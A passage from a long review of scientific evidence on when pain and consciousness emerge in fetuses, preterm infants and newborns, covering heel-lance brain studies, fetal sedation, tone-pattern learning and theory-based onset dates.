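| Pain pathways work | 29–30 weeks | Cortex responds to a heel lance from 25 weeks |
| Distinct sleep states | About 32 weeks | Wake-like brain waves increasingly evident at 26–30 weeks |
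| Workspace circuits established | About 34 weeks | Links within the prefrontal cortex absent before 36 weeks and weak at term |

### How the cortex responds to a needle

Preterm infants in intensive care need frequent blood tests, and researchers can record brain activity while a nurse takes the blood. In 2006 two teams did this with near-infrared spectroscopy, in which a device on the scalp shines light through the skull and measures how much returns. Blood absorbs the light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, so researchers can detect the extra blood that flows to an active part of the cortex.

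Rebeccah Slater, Maria Fitzgerald and colleagues in London tested 18 infants aged 25–45 weeks on 31 occasions, during heel lances that the infants needed anyway. In all but one infant, blood flow rose over the touch area of the cortex on the side opposite the lanced foot. On average, it did not rise on the same side as the foot. The youngest infant, aged 25 weeks and five days, showed a clear response. The average response was nearly three times as large in awake infants as in sleeping ones, and among awake infants it grew with age. The response was slow, peaking 2 to 19 seconds after the lance, with the longest delays in the youngest infants.

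Slater's team also pressed fine filaments against the soles of 11 infants, hard enough to make the foot pull back, and measured no response in the cortex. Infants can therefore withdraw a foot without the cortical activity that accompanies a heel lance, which is a good reason not to infer pain from withdrawal alone.

In *Pain activates cortical areas in the preterm newborn brain* (2006), Bartocci, Bergqvist and colleagues studied 40 infants born at 28–36 weeks, who were 25 to 42 hours old and quietly awake at the start. A nurse wiped the back of one hand with disinfectant for 30 seconds and then put a needle into a vein. Oxygen-rich blood increased over the touch areas on both sides of the brain during the wiping, and increased further after the needle. In 11 infants the researchers also recorded from the visual area at the back of the head and found no change, so the increase over the touch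 areas was probably not part of a general rush of blood to the head caused by a faster heartbeat.

The two studies disagree about touch and age. Slater's team found no response to touch, while Bartocci and colleagues found one in both hemispheres. Bartocci's team rubbed the skin with wet cotton for half a minute, which is a much longer stimulus than the press of a filament that Slater's team used. That difference may explain the disagreement, as may the different quantities the teams measured in the blood. The response to the painful procedure grew with age in Slater's study, but in Bartocci's it was larger in infants born earlier and in those who had been out of the womb for more hours. Some of Slater's older infants had spent weeks in hospital, so experience outside the womb may account for part of the increase she saw.

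Bartocci and colleagues, who included Lagercrantz, concluded that the responses implied "conscious sensory perception in preterm neonates", but wrote that any link between their signal and the intensity or quality of pain was speculative. They suggested that the light might have sampled the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex as well as the touch areas. Lagercrantz and Changeux later used this suggestion as evidence that pain engages the workspace in preterm infants. This evidence is weak because researchers cannot determine from a pair of probes on the scalp which of several neighbouring regions produced the signal, and the anterior cingulate lies deep in the fold between the hemispheres.

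### When the brain begins to tell touch from injury

Blood flow changes over seconds, but scalp electrodes can track brain activity to within thousandths of a second. In *A Shift in Sensory Processing*, Fabrizi, Slater and colleagues (2011) used them to compare infants' brain responses to a heel lance and to a light tap from a small rubber hammer. They first recorded from 18 full-term infants, in whom the lance, but not the tap, produced a distinctive wave 300–700 milliseconds later. They then looked for this wave in a larger group of 41 infants aged 28–45 weeks.

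Younger infants mostly responded with a burst of activity spread over much of the brain. These bursts also occur spontaneously, and many kinds of stimulation can trigger them.

| Response in Fabrizi and colleagues' recordings | Preterm infants | Full-term infants |
|---|---|---|
| Wave specific to the lance | 33% | 63% |
| General burst after the lance | 57% | 13% |
| General burst after the tap | 27% | 10% |
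| General burst with no stimulus | 13% | 10% |

The specific wave became the more common response to a lance at 35–36 weeks, and a specific response to touch became the more common one at 36–37 weeks. Fabrizi and colleagues concluded that circuits able to distinguish the two emerge at 35–37 weeks. Most infants show the wave at 35 weeks, but some show it earlier, since a third of the preterm recordings already contained it. Younger brains also responded more often to the lance than to the tap. Fabrizi and colleagues attribute this to the lance being a stronger stimulus, which is plausible because the bursts looked the same for both.

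Behaviour shows a similar change at about the same time. According to Fitzgerald, infants younger than 33 weeks make the same movements and facial expressions after a lance as after a light touch. Lagercrantz and Changeux listed adult-like grimaces from 28 weeks as a sign of pain, but a grimace is weak evidence of pain if a light touch also produces it.

Even when an infant's brain responds to an injury, it may locate the injury poorly. *Widespread nociceptive maps in the human neonatal somatosensory cortex* reports that painful stimuli activate a wider and less precise area of the cortex than touch does. Infants' reflexes are correspondingly large and disorganised, and sometimes fail to pull the injured part away from the source of harm.

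### Pain networks on brain scans

In adults, pain depends on many connected brain regions. Some register a stimulus's location and strength, others contribute to its unpleasantness, and others help the person interpret and control the pain. Jones and colleagues examined when these regions start to work together, using brain scans from 98 adults and 372 infants. The infants were scanned within two weeks of birth, at 26–42 weeks counted from the mother's last period. They were given no painful stimulus and slept while the scanner recorded slow changes in blood oxygen for 15 minutes. Researchers treat two regions as functionally connected if their activity rises and falls together after accounting for activity in the other regions. Jones and colleagues calculated the strength of this connection for all 66 pairs of 12 regions.

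Before 34 weeks, the sensory, emotional and interpretive networks all had fewer and weaker connections than in adults. The sensory network reached adult levels first, at 34–36 weeks, followed by the emotional network at 36–38 weeks. The interpretive network reached adult strength on average at 36–38 weeks but still lacked some connections at term. In the emotional network, working connections from the front of the insula to the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala appeared especially late, and no infant younger than 32 weeks had either. Activity in these regions is associated with finding pain unpleasant.

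By term, 70% of the sensory connections were stronger than in adults, but this does not mean that newborns feel pain more keenly. The growing brain makes surplus connections that it later prunes, and Jones and colleagues suggest that these could make it harder to tell where a pain is.

Jones and colleagues conclude that preterm infants can register the sensory features of a harmful stimulus but are less able to process it as unpleasant, and cannot consciously appraise it. The claim about appraisal is reasonable if appraisal means thinking about the pain. But they also suggest that newborns may not be consciously aware of a harmful stimulus at all, because the prefrontal cortex is still poorly connected. This suggestion depends on the view that awareness needs the prefrontal cortex, which workspace theorists accept and their rivals reject.

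The scans also provide the least evidence about the youngest infants. Only eight were younger than 32 weeks, and another eight were between 32 and 34 weeks. The infants were asleep, whereas the adults were awake with their eyes open, so some of the differences may come from sleep. Jones and colleagues counted a connection as absent if it was weaker than one they knew to work in the youngest group, so an "absent" connection could still carry a little information.

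### From a cortical response to felt pain

The needle studies show that nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli, involves the cortex from about 25 weeks, so the youngest preterm infants do not react only through the spinal cord and brain stem. This does not show that they feel pain, because the adult cortex also responds to stimuli that people do not consciously perceive, and still responds to some extent under general anaesthesia.

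People born unable to feel pain provide a more direct reason for caution. Researchers have found that harmful stimuli still activate many of the usual pain regions in their brains. If this activity can occur without pain in an adult, the same activity in an infant cannot prove that the infant is suffering.

Calm behaviour does not prove that an infant feels no pain. In *Nociceptive Cortical Activity Is Dissociated from Nociceptive Behavior in Newborn Human Infants*, researchers recorded brain waves and grimaces during heel lances in 49 newborns. The brain waves of 33 showed a clear response to the lance. Infants under more stress had larger brain responses but did not grimace more. A nurse who judged pain from the face alone might therefore underestimate the brain responses of the most stressed infants.

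The evidence for felt pain is stronger when several signs change together. At about 35 weeks, the brain responds differently to a lance and a tap, facial expressions have begun to differ too, and the sensory and emotional networks are approaching adult levels. At 26 weeks, researchers have recorded a slow cortical response in a handful of infants, and behaviour does not differ between injury and touch. Pain is possible at that age, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

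### Sleep and sedation in the womb

A fetus and a preterm infant of 30 weeks have much the same brain, yet Lagercrantz and Changeux credit only the infant with minimal consciousness. They think the fetus is asleep almost all the time and that its surroundings help keep it asleep. Fetal blood contains very little oxygen, a state Lagercrantz compares to being on Mount Everest. Low oxygen raises the level of adenosine, which reduces brain activity. The placenta also supplies steroids that act as anaesthetics and a prostaglandin that promotes sleep. Birth removes these influences, and the baby wakes and is exposed to cold air, light and touch.

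Much of the evidence comes from sheep. In 1986 Henrique Rigatto and colleagues watched fetal lambs through transparent windows fitted into the sides of pregnant ewes. According to Lagercrantz, the lambs never seemed to wake up and make purposeful movements. Pinching made them less active, whereas a pinch wakes a sleeping animal after birth. In 1997 Kelly Crossley and colleagues reported that progesterone, from which the body makes some of the sedating steroids, suppresses arousal in fetal sheep.

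Brain recordings are harder to interpret. *Fetal Sleep* (2025), a review covering several species, describes recordings that Yves Ruckebusch made from fetal lambs and calves in 1971. Large, slow waves alternated with small, fast ones. As in mice, the fast ones could indicate either REM sleep or wakefulness. Researchers therefore have to judge from movement and posture whether a lamb is awake, but a lamb can be awake without moving much. Sheep also develop on a different timetable from humans. A newborn lamb can stand within an hour or so, while a newborn baby cannot hold up its head, so no stage of a lamb's development corresponds exactly to a human fetus of 26 weeks.

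Dominsky and Solt reject the claim that human fetuses are continuously sedated. They cite work by Carlo Bellieni and colleagues that classed fetuses as quietly or actively awake for about 9–21% of the time in the last weeks of pregnancy. Vibration and the mother's voice could also rouse them. Dominsky and Solt add that a high concentration of a sedating substance does not by itself show a strong effect, because the effect depends on the fetal brain's receptors and circuits. For example, GABA, the neurotransmitter through which many anaesthetics work, mostly quiets neurons in adults, but Lagercrantz and Changeux themselves describe it as the main excitatory neurotransmitter in fetal life.

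Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists has also changed its position. In 2010 it endorsed the view that the fetus never truly wakes in the womb. According to Dominsky and Solt, the college no longer used continuous sedation as a central argument in its 2022 review, although it still judged pain unlikely before 28 weeks.

These objections refute the claim that a fetus is *always* unconscious, but they apply mainly to the end of pregnancy. Bellieni's figures don't cover fetuses at 26 weeks, and even near term they indicate that the fetus is asleep at least four-fifths of the time. Sleep alone doesn't rule out pain, though, because pain can wake a sleeping person, so the question is whether a needle could wake the fetus. The main evidence that it could not comes from the lambs that went still when researchers pinched them.

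Leaving the womb may change less for the youngest infants than for older ones. Lagercrantz and Changeux write that preterm infants may open their eyes and make minimal eye contact with their mothers, but that those younger than 26 weeks have closed eyes and seem constantly asleep. If a 25-week infant hardly wakes even in an incubator, it differs from a fetus of the same age mostly in chemistry, whose effect in humans nobody has measured directly.

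### Learning sound patterns before birth

The best tests of what a fetus can learn use sound, because researchers cannot ask a fetus to look at anything. Fetuses begin responding to low-pitched noise at about 16 weeks. The auditory cortex starts to respond to sound at around 26 weeks in preterm infants, and scans have detected this response in fetuses at 33 weeks.

In 2021 Julia Moser, Hubert Preissl and colleagues published a test of whether fetuses can learn a more complicated pattern of sounds. They studied 56 fetuses between 25 and 40 weeks using magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields from outside the mother's abdomen. Each fetus heard groups of four tones, either all the same or with a last tone of a different pitch. A brain can react to a different last tone just by comparing it with the one before, so the researchers made one kind of group common and the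 other rare. When most groups end in a different tone, a group of four identical tones is unexpected, and the brain can detect this only if it has learned the pattern of the whole group.

Only fetuses older than 35 weeks did so reliably. Moser and colleagues took the result as support for conscious processing before birth, because adults usually show a late brain response to the rare groups only if they are aware of the pattern. But a 2015 study found that the brains of some comatose patients also detected such patterns, so detecting them may not require awareness.

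The result is awkward for Lagercrantz and Changeux. Either the learning needs awareness and some fetuses are conscious in the womb after all, or it does not and a fairly complicated form of learning cannot serve as a sign of consciousness in newborns. Lagercrantz would presumably accept the second, since he notes that newborns can learn while asleep.

Fetuses can also remember what they have heard. In 2013 Eino Partanen and colleagues reported on babies whose mothers had played recordings of a made-up word, "tatata", from the 29th week of pregnancy. After birth, these babies' brains responded more strongly to changes in the word than the brains of babies who had not heard it, and the effect was larger in babies who had heard it more often. This is good evidence that fetuses in the last trimester form memories lasting for days. Because the exposure continued until birth, the study cannot show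 how early the memory began.

### The dispute over experience before 24 weeks

If experience requires the cortex, a fetus younger than about 23 weeks cannot experience anything. In *Reconsidering fetal pain*, Derbyshire and Bockmann (2020) argue that neuroscientific evidence does not firmly rule out pain before that age. The two hold opposite views on the morality of abortion, and Derbyshire had earlier argued that pain requires about a year of development after birth.

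Their first argument is that the cortex may be less important to pain than researchers assumed. They cite a patient who still felt pain despite extensive damage to the cortical regions that supposedly produce it, and people who cannot feel pain but still show activity in these regions. Together, the cases suggest that activity in these regions is neither necessary nor sufficient for pain. But the patient still had other parts of the cortex, and an adult brain that once had a full set of connections, so the case doesn't show that a brain could feel pain before any thalamic fibres had entered the cortex.

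Derbyshire and Bockmann's second argument is that the subplate could temporarily function in place of the cortex. Thalamic fibres reach it from about 12 weeks. In young ferrets, sounds trigger activity in the subplate, and neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring pitches, much as they later do in the auditory cortex. They expect a similar map of the body to form there for touch and pain, and they call the early connections functional and equivalent to the later ones in the cortex. The ferret experiment supports "functional" better than "equivalent". The pitch map shows that the subplate receives orderly information, but the retina does too, so the map is not enough to show that the subplate can do what the cortex does.

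Derbyshire and Bockmann think Björn Merker's proposal that experience depends on the brain stem is at least as defensible as one based on the cortex. The brain stem, which includes the midbrain, matures earlier than the cortex, so under this proposal experience could begin earlier too. But the children born without most of their cortex are awake when they smile or cry, so they are better evidence about infants outside the womb than about a 20-week fetus, which may never be awake. Blindsight is also as much of a problem for this proposal as it is for Barron and Klein's case for insects.

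Whether a fetus can feel pain also depends on what counts as pain. According to the definition most pain researchers used until 2020, each person learns to apply the word "pain" through injuries in early life. Many took this to mean that pain involves reflection. Derbyshire and Bockmann accept that no fetus could reflect in this way, but they propose that it might have a pain that "just is", without understanding what it is or where it comes from. This resembles Zelazo's minimal consciousness. Such pain is easier to imagine in a fetus but much harder to test for, because pain that had no further effect on memory or understanding would leave few signs.

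Researchers can measure stress at this age. In the 1990s, Nicholas Fisk, Xenophon Giannakoulopoulos and colleagues compared two groups of fetuses. In the first, a needle passed through tissue with nerves into a vein in the fetus's abdomen. In the second, it went into the umbilical cord where it joins the placenta, which has no nerves. Stress hormones rose only in the first group, and giving the fetus the painkiller fentanyl beforehand reduced the response. Dominsky and Solt date such responses to as early as 18–20 weeks.

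The comparison shows that the fetus's body responds to the injury and not just to the procedure. But Lagercrantz attributes these hormonal reactions to structures below the cortex, and surgery can raise stress hormones in an anaesthetised adult who feels nothing. Fentanyl's effect does not settle whether the fetus feels pain, because opioids also act on the spinal cord and brain stem.

Dominsky and Solt distinguish between necessary and sufficient conditions for pain. If a mature cortex is not necessary, experience before 24 weeks becomes possible, but that does not make the subplate or midbrain sufficient for it. They note that some researchers consider pain biologically plausible from 20–22 weeks, and take "plausible" to mean only that the evidence does not exclude it. Derbyshire goes slightly further in *What we can say about fetal pain*, arguing that some changes in behaviour, including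 a few in the womb, probably require direct sensory experience. This remains a guess because there is no way to tell felt sensation from unfelt sensory processing in a fetus.

### A 26-week preterm infant and the five clauses

Changeux's criterion is based on abilities, so it can be applied to a preterm infant of 26 weeks without first knowing what the infant feels. The infant clearly meets the clause on spontaneous movement, since fetuses start to move months earlier and preterm infants stretch and twist unprompted.

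Representations are much less certain. Lancing one heel produces activity on the opposite side of the cortex, which satisfies the loose reading, but nobody has shown that an infant meets the strict one at 26 weeks. The nearest evidence comes from slightly older infants. In 2012 Leïla Marcus and colleagues found that preterm infants from 28 weeks held a small object for less and less time as it became familiar, then held one of a different shape for longer. According to Lagercrantz, infants born two to three months early can also distinguish spoken syllables such as "ga" and "ba".

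Evidence of memory starts earlier but is limited. Fetuses of 22–23 weeks move in response to a vibrating electric toothbrush and stop reacting after several repetitions. This is habituation, which also occurs in the single-celled organism *Stentor*. In 2009 Chantal Dirix and colleagues found that fetuses of 30 weeks remembered a vibration for ten minutes, and that fetuses of 34 weeks still remembered it four weeks later. Long-term memory is therefore well supported by 34 weeks but has not been shown at 26 weeks.

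Lagercrantz and Changeux mention that preterm infants avoid harmful stimuli, but this doesn't satisfy the fourth clause. Pulling a foot away is a reflex that isn't guided by a stored representation, and at this age a light touch can trigger it too. As for exploration, a 26-week infant may briefly open its eyes, but there is no sign that what it sees changes what it does next.

The infant passes one clause outright and another on a loose reading, fewer than the nematode worm does. This is partly because researchers can train thousands of worms but can run very few tests on a fragile infant in intensive care. These results are still a poor basis for Changeux's claim in the 2006 lecture that preterm infants of 25–30 weeks have minimal consciousness. He supported it with a comparison to newborn rodents and with what the infant's cortex can process, and did not check the infant against his own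 list.

By 2009 he and Lagercrantz were more cautious, and wrote that an infant born before 26 weeks might not reach even minimal consciousness because its brain networks were too immature. In 2014 Lagercrantz proposed earlier dates. He wrote that consciousness cannot emerge before 24 weeks and that preterm infants are probably conscious of pain from about 25 weeks, but in the same paper's advice to doctors he wrote that they are conscious of pain and express emotions from about the 23rd week. These dates all follow the growth of the thalamic fibres. An infant could have the fibres and still fail most of the five clauses, so the anatomical dates and the behavioural criterion can lead to different conclusions about the same infant.

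## Newborns and young infants: the evidence for experience

After an uncomplicated birth, a baby usually stays awake for about two hours, with its eyes wide open and pupils large. It then falls asleep and wakes only for short periods over the next few days. Lagercrantz regards this first waking as the start of human consciousness, because he thinks the fetus has been asleep almost all the time.

### Waking at birth

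The end of the placenta's sedation and the flood of new sensations could both help wake a baby at birth. Vaginal delivery also raises stress hormones such as adrenaline and noradrenaline to about 20 times their level in a resting adult. Noradrenaline also promotes alertness within the brain, and Lagercrantz and Changeux report that its turnover in the rat brain increases two- to threefold at birth. They suspect that acetylcholine contributes as well. The beta-2 knockout mice rouse less readily than normal mice, as do newborn pups whose mothers received nicotine during pregnancy.

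The hormone surge probably helps but is not essential. Babies born by planned caesarean before labour begins have a much smaller surge, yet they wake and cry too. The flood of new sensations seems more important. Frohlich and Bayne (2024), in *Markers of consciousness in infants*, describe evidence that a spinal anaesthetic, which blocks signals from the body without acting directly on the brain, produces brain waves like those of sleep in young infants. Very young infants may need a steady supply of signals from the body to stay awake.

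Lagercrantz restated his argument in a 2025 paper on the awakening of the newborn. In *Infant Consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira (2026) classes his argument as a "natal" view, which holds that arousal and sensory input start consciousness at birth. Koch gives a similar account in his Scientific American column *When Does Consciousness Arise*, in which the baby draws its first breath, wakes up and "begins to experience life".

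The physiology explains why a newborn is awake, but patients in a vegetative state also open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking. The natal view therefore needs separate evidence that a newborn's brain can support experience once it is awake. It also assumes that the fetus had no experience, an assumption that rests on the disputed claim about sedation. *The fetal pain paradox* (2023) rejects that claim, arguing that the fetus's own sedatives act as anaesthetics only when injected in high doses.

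*When does consciousness arise* (Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull, 2026) suggests that the first feelings come earlier, in the third trimester. They argue that consciousness began with feelings such as hunger and pain and depends on two systems in the upper brain stem. One keeps the brain awake, and the other, the periaqueductal grey, makes experience pleasant or unpleasant. Both mature well before the cortex, and extensive damage to the periaqueductal grey eliminates nearly all behavioural signs of consciousness in several mammals. This is good evidence that the region is necessary for consciousness in those animals, but it does not show that the region is enough for feeling in a fetus whose cortex has barely begun to work.

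### Carrying a marker from adults to infants

Newborns can't report what they see, as adults can, or learn to press a key, as monkeys can, so researchers start with evidence from adults. *Are Infants Conscious?* (Passos-Ferreira, 2023) describes this method as an inference to the best explanation. Researchers find a behaviour or brain response that accompanies reported experience in adults and infer a general principle that links the two. They then look for the same response in infants. If they find it, and the principle holds at that age, experience is the best explanation.

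We can't infer pain from a newborn's response if the response has other causes. In 2015 Sezgi Goksan, Rebeccah Slater and colleagues scanned newborns and adults while poking them with a retracting rod. Of the 20 brain regions that became active in adults, 18 also did in newborns, and the newborns' brains responded to a force of 128 millinewtons much as the adults' did to 512. The scans cannot show that the rod hurt the newborns, because most of these regions also respond to noticeable but painless sounds, lights and touches. The results are still consistent with newborns feeling pain, perhaps more readily than adults do.

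Infant brains also send signals more slowly than adult brains, partly because many of their fibres still lack the fatty coating that speeds transmission. A response that takes 300 milliseconds in an adult may take three times as long in a baby, and may be weaker and differently shaped. Researchers have to decide how much a baby's response can differ from the adult one and still count as the same, and they can't check by asking the baby what it saw, as they could with an adult.

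A missing response is also ambiguous, because a baby might have experiences before its brain can produce the response that indicates them in adults, just as people have experiences before they can talk about them.

### The late response to faces

In 2013 Sid Kouider, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues looked for the workspace theory's main marker in 80 infants aged 5, 12 and 15 months. The infants watched faces that appeared for different lengths of time between masking patterns, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. In adults, the early brain response grows steadily the longer a picture stays on the screen. A later response, at about 300 milliseconds, is nearly absent until the picture lasts long enough for people to report seeing it, and then rises sharply.

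Infants of all three ages showed a late response with a similar jump. The response began at about 750 milliseconds in the older infants and at about 900 in the five-month-olds, in whom it was weak. The jump came at roughly the display times at which earlier behavioural tests suggested that infants begin to notice a face. This match is the most persuasive part of the result, since a slow wave alone could have many causes.

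Changeux and colleagues treat the infants' late response as equivalent to ignition in adults. Koch and others doubt that the adult wave is a reliable marker of consciousness, because some comatose patients produce a similar wave and some conscious adults do not. Even if Changeux is right about the wave, the experiment cannot support his claim that newborns have "basic consciousness", because the youngest infants tested were five months old.

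### The attentional blink

Adults often miss the second of two targets in a rapid stream of pictures if it appears 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first. Psychologists call this the attentional blink. It occurs in adults only if they consciously perceive the first target, which seems to occupy them briefly and prevent them from noticing the second.

Jean-Rémy Hochmann and Kouider adapted the task for infants in 2022, using faces as targets and measuring where the infants looked. The blink lasted about 1,200 milliseconds in five-month-olds, compared with about 200 in three-year-olds and adults doing the same task. The infants' blink fits the 900-millisecond delay in the earlier experiment. Although gaze and brain recordings are very different measures, both suggest that a five-month-old needs about a second to process one face.

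Passos-Ferreira's *Can We Detect Consciousness in Newborn Infants?* (2024) describes a related result from three-month-olds, who saw a teddy bear followed by a face. As they processed the bear, their pupils widened and their brains produced a late response.

The attentional blink shows that a baby's brain has a bottleneck, but unconscious processing might have bottlenecks too. Young infants are also slow to look away from whatever has caught their attention, which could be enough to make them miss the next picture. Passos-Ferreira notes doubts about whether infants younger than six months have a true attentional blink.

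### Tone patterns in newborns

The evidence from newborns comes mainly from the tone task that Moser and colleagues also used on fetuses. In this task, a brain can detect that a rare group of tones is unusual only if it has learned how most groups end. Adults' brains usually produce a late response to the rare group only when the adults are awake and paying attention.

In 2020, a year before the fetal study, Moser, Preissl and colleagues used a version of this task and the same magnetic recording method on 20 babies in the first weeks of life. The babies' brains responded when the last tone in a group differed from the others. Only babies in an active state, as indicated by highly variable heart rates, showed a late response to the rare group. Anja Basirat, Dehaene and Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz had already found responses to both kinds of surprise in awake three-month-olds, with a slow wave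 at 800 to 1,000 milliseconds.

The dependence on the babies' state strengthens the comparison with adults, who also need to be alert. *Cross-paradigm fNIRS brain activity in 1-month-old infants* (2026) reports on sleeping babies, 181 in rural Gambia and 58 in Britain. Their brain responses declined as a sound repeated, but the researchers found no renewed response to a new sound. This fits the idea that babies must be awake to detect some kinds of novelty, but the study cannot test that idea properly because it had no awake group and measured slow changes in blood oxygen.

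The newborn result is also more convincing than Moser and colleagues' later one in fetuses. The newborns responded both to the rare group and to a different tone within a group. Dehaene-Lambertz pointed out that the fetuses responded only to the rare group, so they may have heard each group as a single sound.

Passos-Ferreira calls this a strong initial case for conscious perception in newborns, arguing that nobody has observed people detecting such patterns unconsciously. The 2015 study of comatose patients appears to be a counterexample. If those patients were unconscious, the late response shows that a newborn's brain can learn a rule about groups of sounds, but not necessarily that the newborn consciously hears them.

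### Brain networks at birth

In adults, the default mode network is most active when the mind wanders or a person thinks about themselves. Two other networks, for attention and for control of behaviour, are most active when the person deals with the outside world. The default mode network tends to become less active when the other two become more active, and vice versa. Deep anaesthesia and severe brain injury disrupt this alternation, even in patients who are awake but seem unaware.

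Hu, Cusack and Naci (2022), in *Typical and disrupted brain circuitry for conscious awareness*, looked for the three networks in scans of infants and 176 adults. They measured how closely activity in 19 regions rose and fell together. A network counted as present if its regions were more strongly linked to one another than to those of the other two.

| Group | Number | Average age at scan | Networks present | Default mode and attention least closely linked |
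|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-term newborns | 282 | 41 weeks | All three | Yes |
| Preterm infants scanned at term age | 73 | 41 weeks | All three, two of them weaker than after full-term birth | Yes |
| Preterm infants scanned earlier | 73 | 35 weeks | Attention only | No |

The ages again count from the mother's last period. Hu and colleagues also compared two scans of the same 37 preterm infants. Between the scans, the control network became more coherent, and the default mode and attention networks became more distinct from each other. The researchers concluded that the circuitry for integrating information across the brain is present by full-term birth but not before.

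The last column of the table describes something weaker than the adult alternation. Hu and colleagues counted the relationship as present if the default mode and attention networks had the weakest link of the three pairs, even if one did not become less active when the other became more active. In 2013 Wei Gao and colleagues found no opposing activity in 51 full-term newborns, although it was apparent at one year. When Hu and colleagues had a computer group regions by the similarity of their activity, the adults' regions separated into the three networks, but the newborns' did not. Another team using scans from the same project found no complete default mode network in newborns.

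The newborns were asleep in the scanner, so the scans could show at most that they had some of what consciousness requires. Hu and colleagues claim only a "capacity" for conscious experience, and they expect such experience to be limited.

### Masking and feedback in the visual cortex

One set of results counts against early visual experience. According to recurrent processing theory, signals first sweep forward through the visual cortex, from areas that detect simple features to areas that recognise objects. The theory holds that this sweep is unconscious, and that a person sees something only when later areas send signals back to earlier ones.

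In 2021 Yusuke Nakashima, So Kanazawa and Masami Yamaguchi tested infants with a mask that seems to interfere with this feedback. Four dots surround an object and stay on the screen after it disappears. Adults fail to see the object, probably because only the dots remain when the feedback arrives. Infants older than about seven months also failed to perceive it, but younger infants did, judging by where they looked. A different mask gave a similar result in infants under six months.

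Nakashima and colleagues suggest that the younger babies did better than adults because they had little feedback for the mask to disrupt. Anatomical studies also indicate that feedback connections are immature at that age. If visual experience requires feedback, a four-month-old could respond to an object without consciously seeing it, much as people with blindsight appear to.

Passos-Ferreira describes two other interpretations. Young infants might lack the feedback and still see, in which case recurrent processing theory is wrong. Or they might have enough feedback to see, but not the kind that the mask disrupts. Supporters of the theory had already distinguished early feedback within the visual areas from later feedback that starts in the frontal and parietal cortex. If the mask interferes only with the later kind, infants could see without being affected by it. Passos-Ferreira admits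 this is somewhat speculative.

The experiment is good evidence that visual processing changes in the second half of the first year. It is evidence against experience in younger infants only for someone more confident in the theory than in the ordinary judgement that a four-month-old can see. The result is also in tension with Kouider's experiment, in which masks did affect five-month-olds. The two teams used different masks, which may explain the discrepancy, since a dense pattern shown just before and after a face may disrupt even the first sweep of signals.

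### Dating the onset from a theory

Researchers can also start from a theory of consciousness and work out when infants first meet its requirements. Passos-Ferreira has done this for most of the major theories.

| Theory | What experience requires | Implied onset |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | A system that integrates information | Birth or earlier |
| Brain-stem theories | Working systems for arousal and feeling | Third trimester, or before 24 weeks on some versions |
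| First-order representationalism | Perceptions that can directly affect wants and actions | By birth |
| Global neuronal workspace | Broadcasting across the cortex | Around birth if a primitive workspace is enough; perhaps about five months if not |
| Recurrent processing theory | Feedback within the sensory cortex | About six or seven months, or earlier if masks disrupt only later feedback |
| Higher-order theories | Awareness of one's own mental states | After the first birthday on demanding versions; possibly by birth on modest ones |

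Most of these theories give more than one date for the onset of consciousness. Their supporters developed them to explain the difference between what adults consciously see and what they do not, and had no need to specify the weakest workspace or simplest self-awareness that would be enough for consciousness. The entry for integrated information theory is more definite but less informative than it looks. The theory allows even a thermostat to be conscious to some degree, so it would be surprising if a newborn were not. Panpsychism, the view that some of the basic constituents of matter have experience, makes infant consciousness very likely but does not date its onset.

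A date derived from a theory is only as reliable as the theory, and no theory of consciousness is generally accepted. Averaging the dates would not help much, because at most one or two of these theories can be right.

### Looking for clusters of markers

In *Consciousness in the cradle*, Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues (2023) proposed a method that does not depend on choosing a theory of consciousness. Researchers collect many markers of consciousness that work in adults and look for an age at which several of them appear in infants, so no single marker has to be reliable. The method resembles the one Pennartz and colleagues proposed for animals, but its aim is to find the age at which consciousness begins.

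Frohlich and Bayne add that a marker found in an infant is good evidence of consciousness if it rarely occurs without consciousness, but a missing marker is evidence against consciousness only if conscious beings rarely lack it. Speech, for example, is a very good sign of consciousness when present, but its absence means little because many conscious people cannot speak.

Besides the tone patterns, networks and attentional blink, their cluster includes the McGurk effect, an illusion in which a person who is played "ba" while watching lips form "ga" usually hears "da". In adults, the illusion disappears when experimenters keep the lips out of awareness, so combining the sound with the lip movements seems to require seeing the lips consciously. Infants show the effect consistently from five months and less consistently from four. At four months, infants can also stop themselves from glancing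 at a flash when they have learned that something more attractive will appear elsewhere.

Frohlich and Bayne conclude that consciousness is probably present by five months, if not earlier. They find it plausible that babies have at least brief periods of consciousness from birth or soon after, but note that nobody has yet observed the cluster's behavioural markers at birth. Some markers are present in newborns and others appear only months later, so the method is better at identifying an age by which consciousness is likely to be present than the age at which it begins.

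The markers are also less independent than they look. The tone patterns and the responses to faces both rely on a late brain wave, and supporters of the workspace theory interpret the attentional blink in terms of the same processing. If that processing reflects attention or readiness to report rather than experience, researchers could misread several markers at once. The McGurk effect is useful because it rests on a different kind of evidence.

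Another marker could reduce this dependence. In adults, researchers give the cortex a magnetic pulse and measure how complex its response is. The response is simpler in deep sleep and under general anaesthesia than in wakefulness, and the measure distinguishes these states very accurately. Magnetic pulses are not acceptable in young infants, so Frohlich, Bayne and others want to use sounds or other sensations instead. In early recordings, spontaneous brain activity becomes more complex around birth, as one would expect if consciousness were emerging, but the response to sound becomes simpler.

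Consciousness researchers mostly think newborns have experiences. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026), in *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, report answers from 247 people who registered for two conferences in 2025. Three quarters said newborns are typically conscious, 9% said they are not, and the rest were undecided. The largest group, 44%, thought consciousness begins after 24 weeks of pregnancy but before birth. Only 10% chose birth, which is Lagercrantz's view. About 60% considered behavioural or brain markers a good guide, compared with 30% for theories.

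Only about a fifth of those registered for the conferences replied, and one conference was about infant consciousness, so the sample may favour people who already find the idea plausible. In answer to another question, about 74% said that some fish are conscious, and 41% said that some worms are. Many respondents therefore accept consciousness in animals that would fail several of the tests used on infants.

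### The case for a start after the first birthday

In 2003, the psychologists Josef Perner and Zoltan Dienes argued that consciousness begins much later. They considered when children first talk, deliberately control their actions, and explicitly remember past events, all of which seem to require awareness in adults. They also considered when a child could have the simplest thoughts about its own mental states. Their tentative estimate was 12 to 15 months, give or take three months.

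Several relevant abilities do appear around that age. Most children speak their first words at about a year. An eight-month-old who has repeatedly found a toy in one place often reaches there again after watching someone hide it elsewhere, whereas a one-year-old usually resists the habit. By 14 months, many children can copy a new action a week after seeing it. Adults with amnesia do badly on similar tests, which suggests copying after a delay requires explicit memory.

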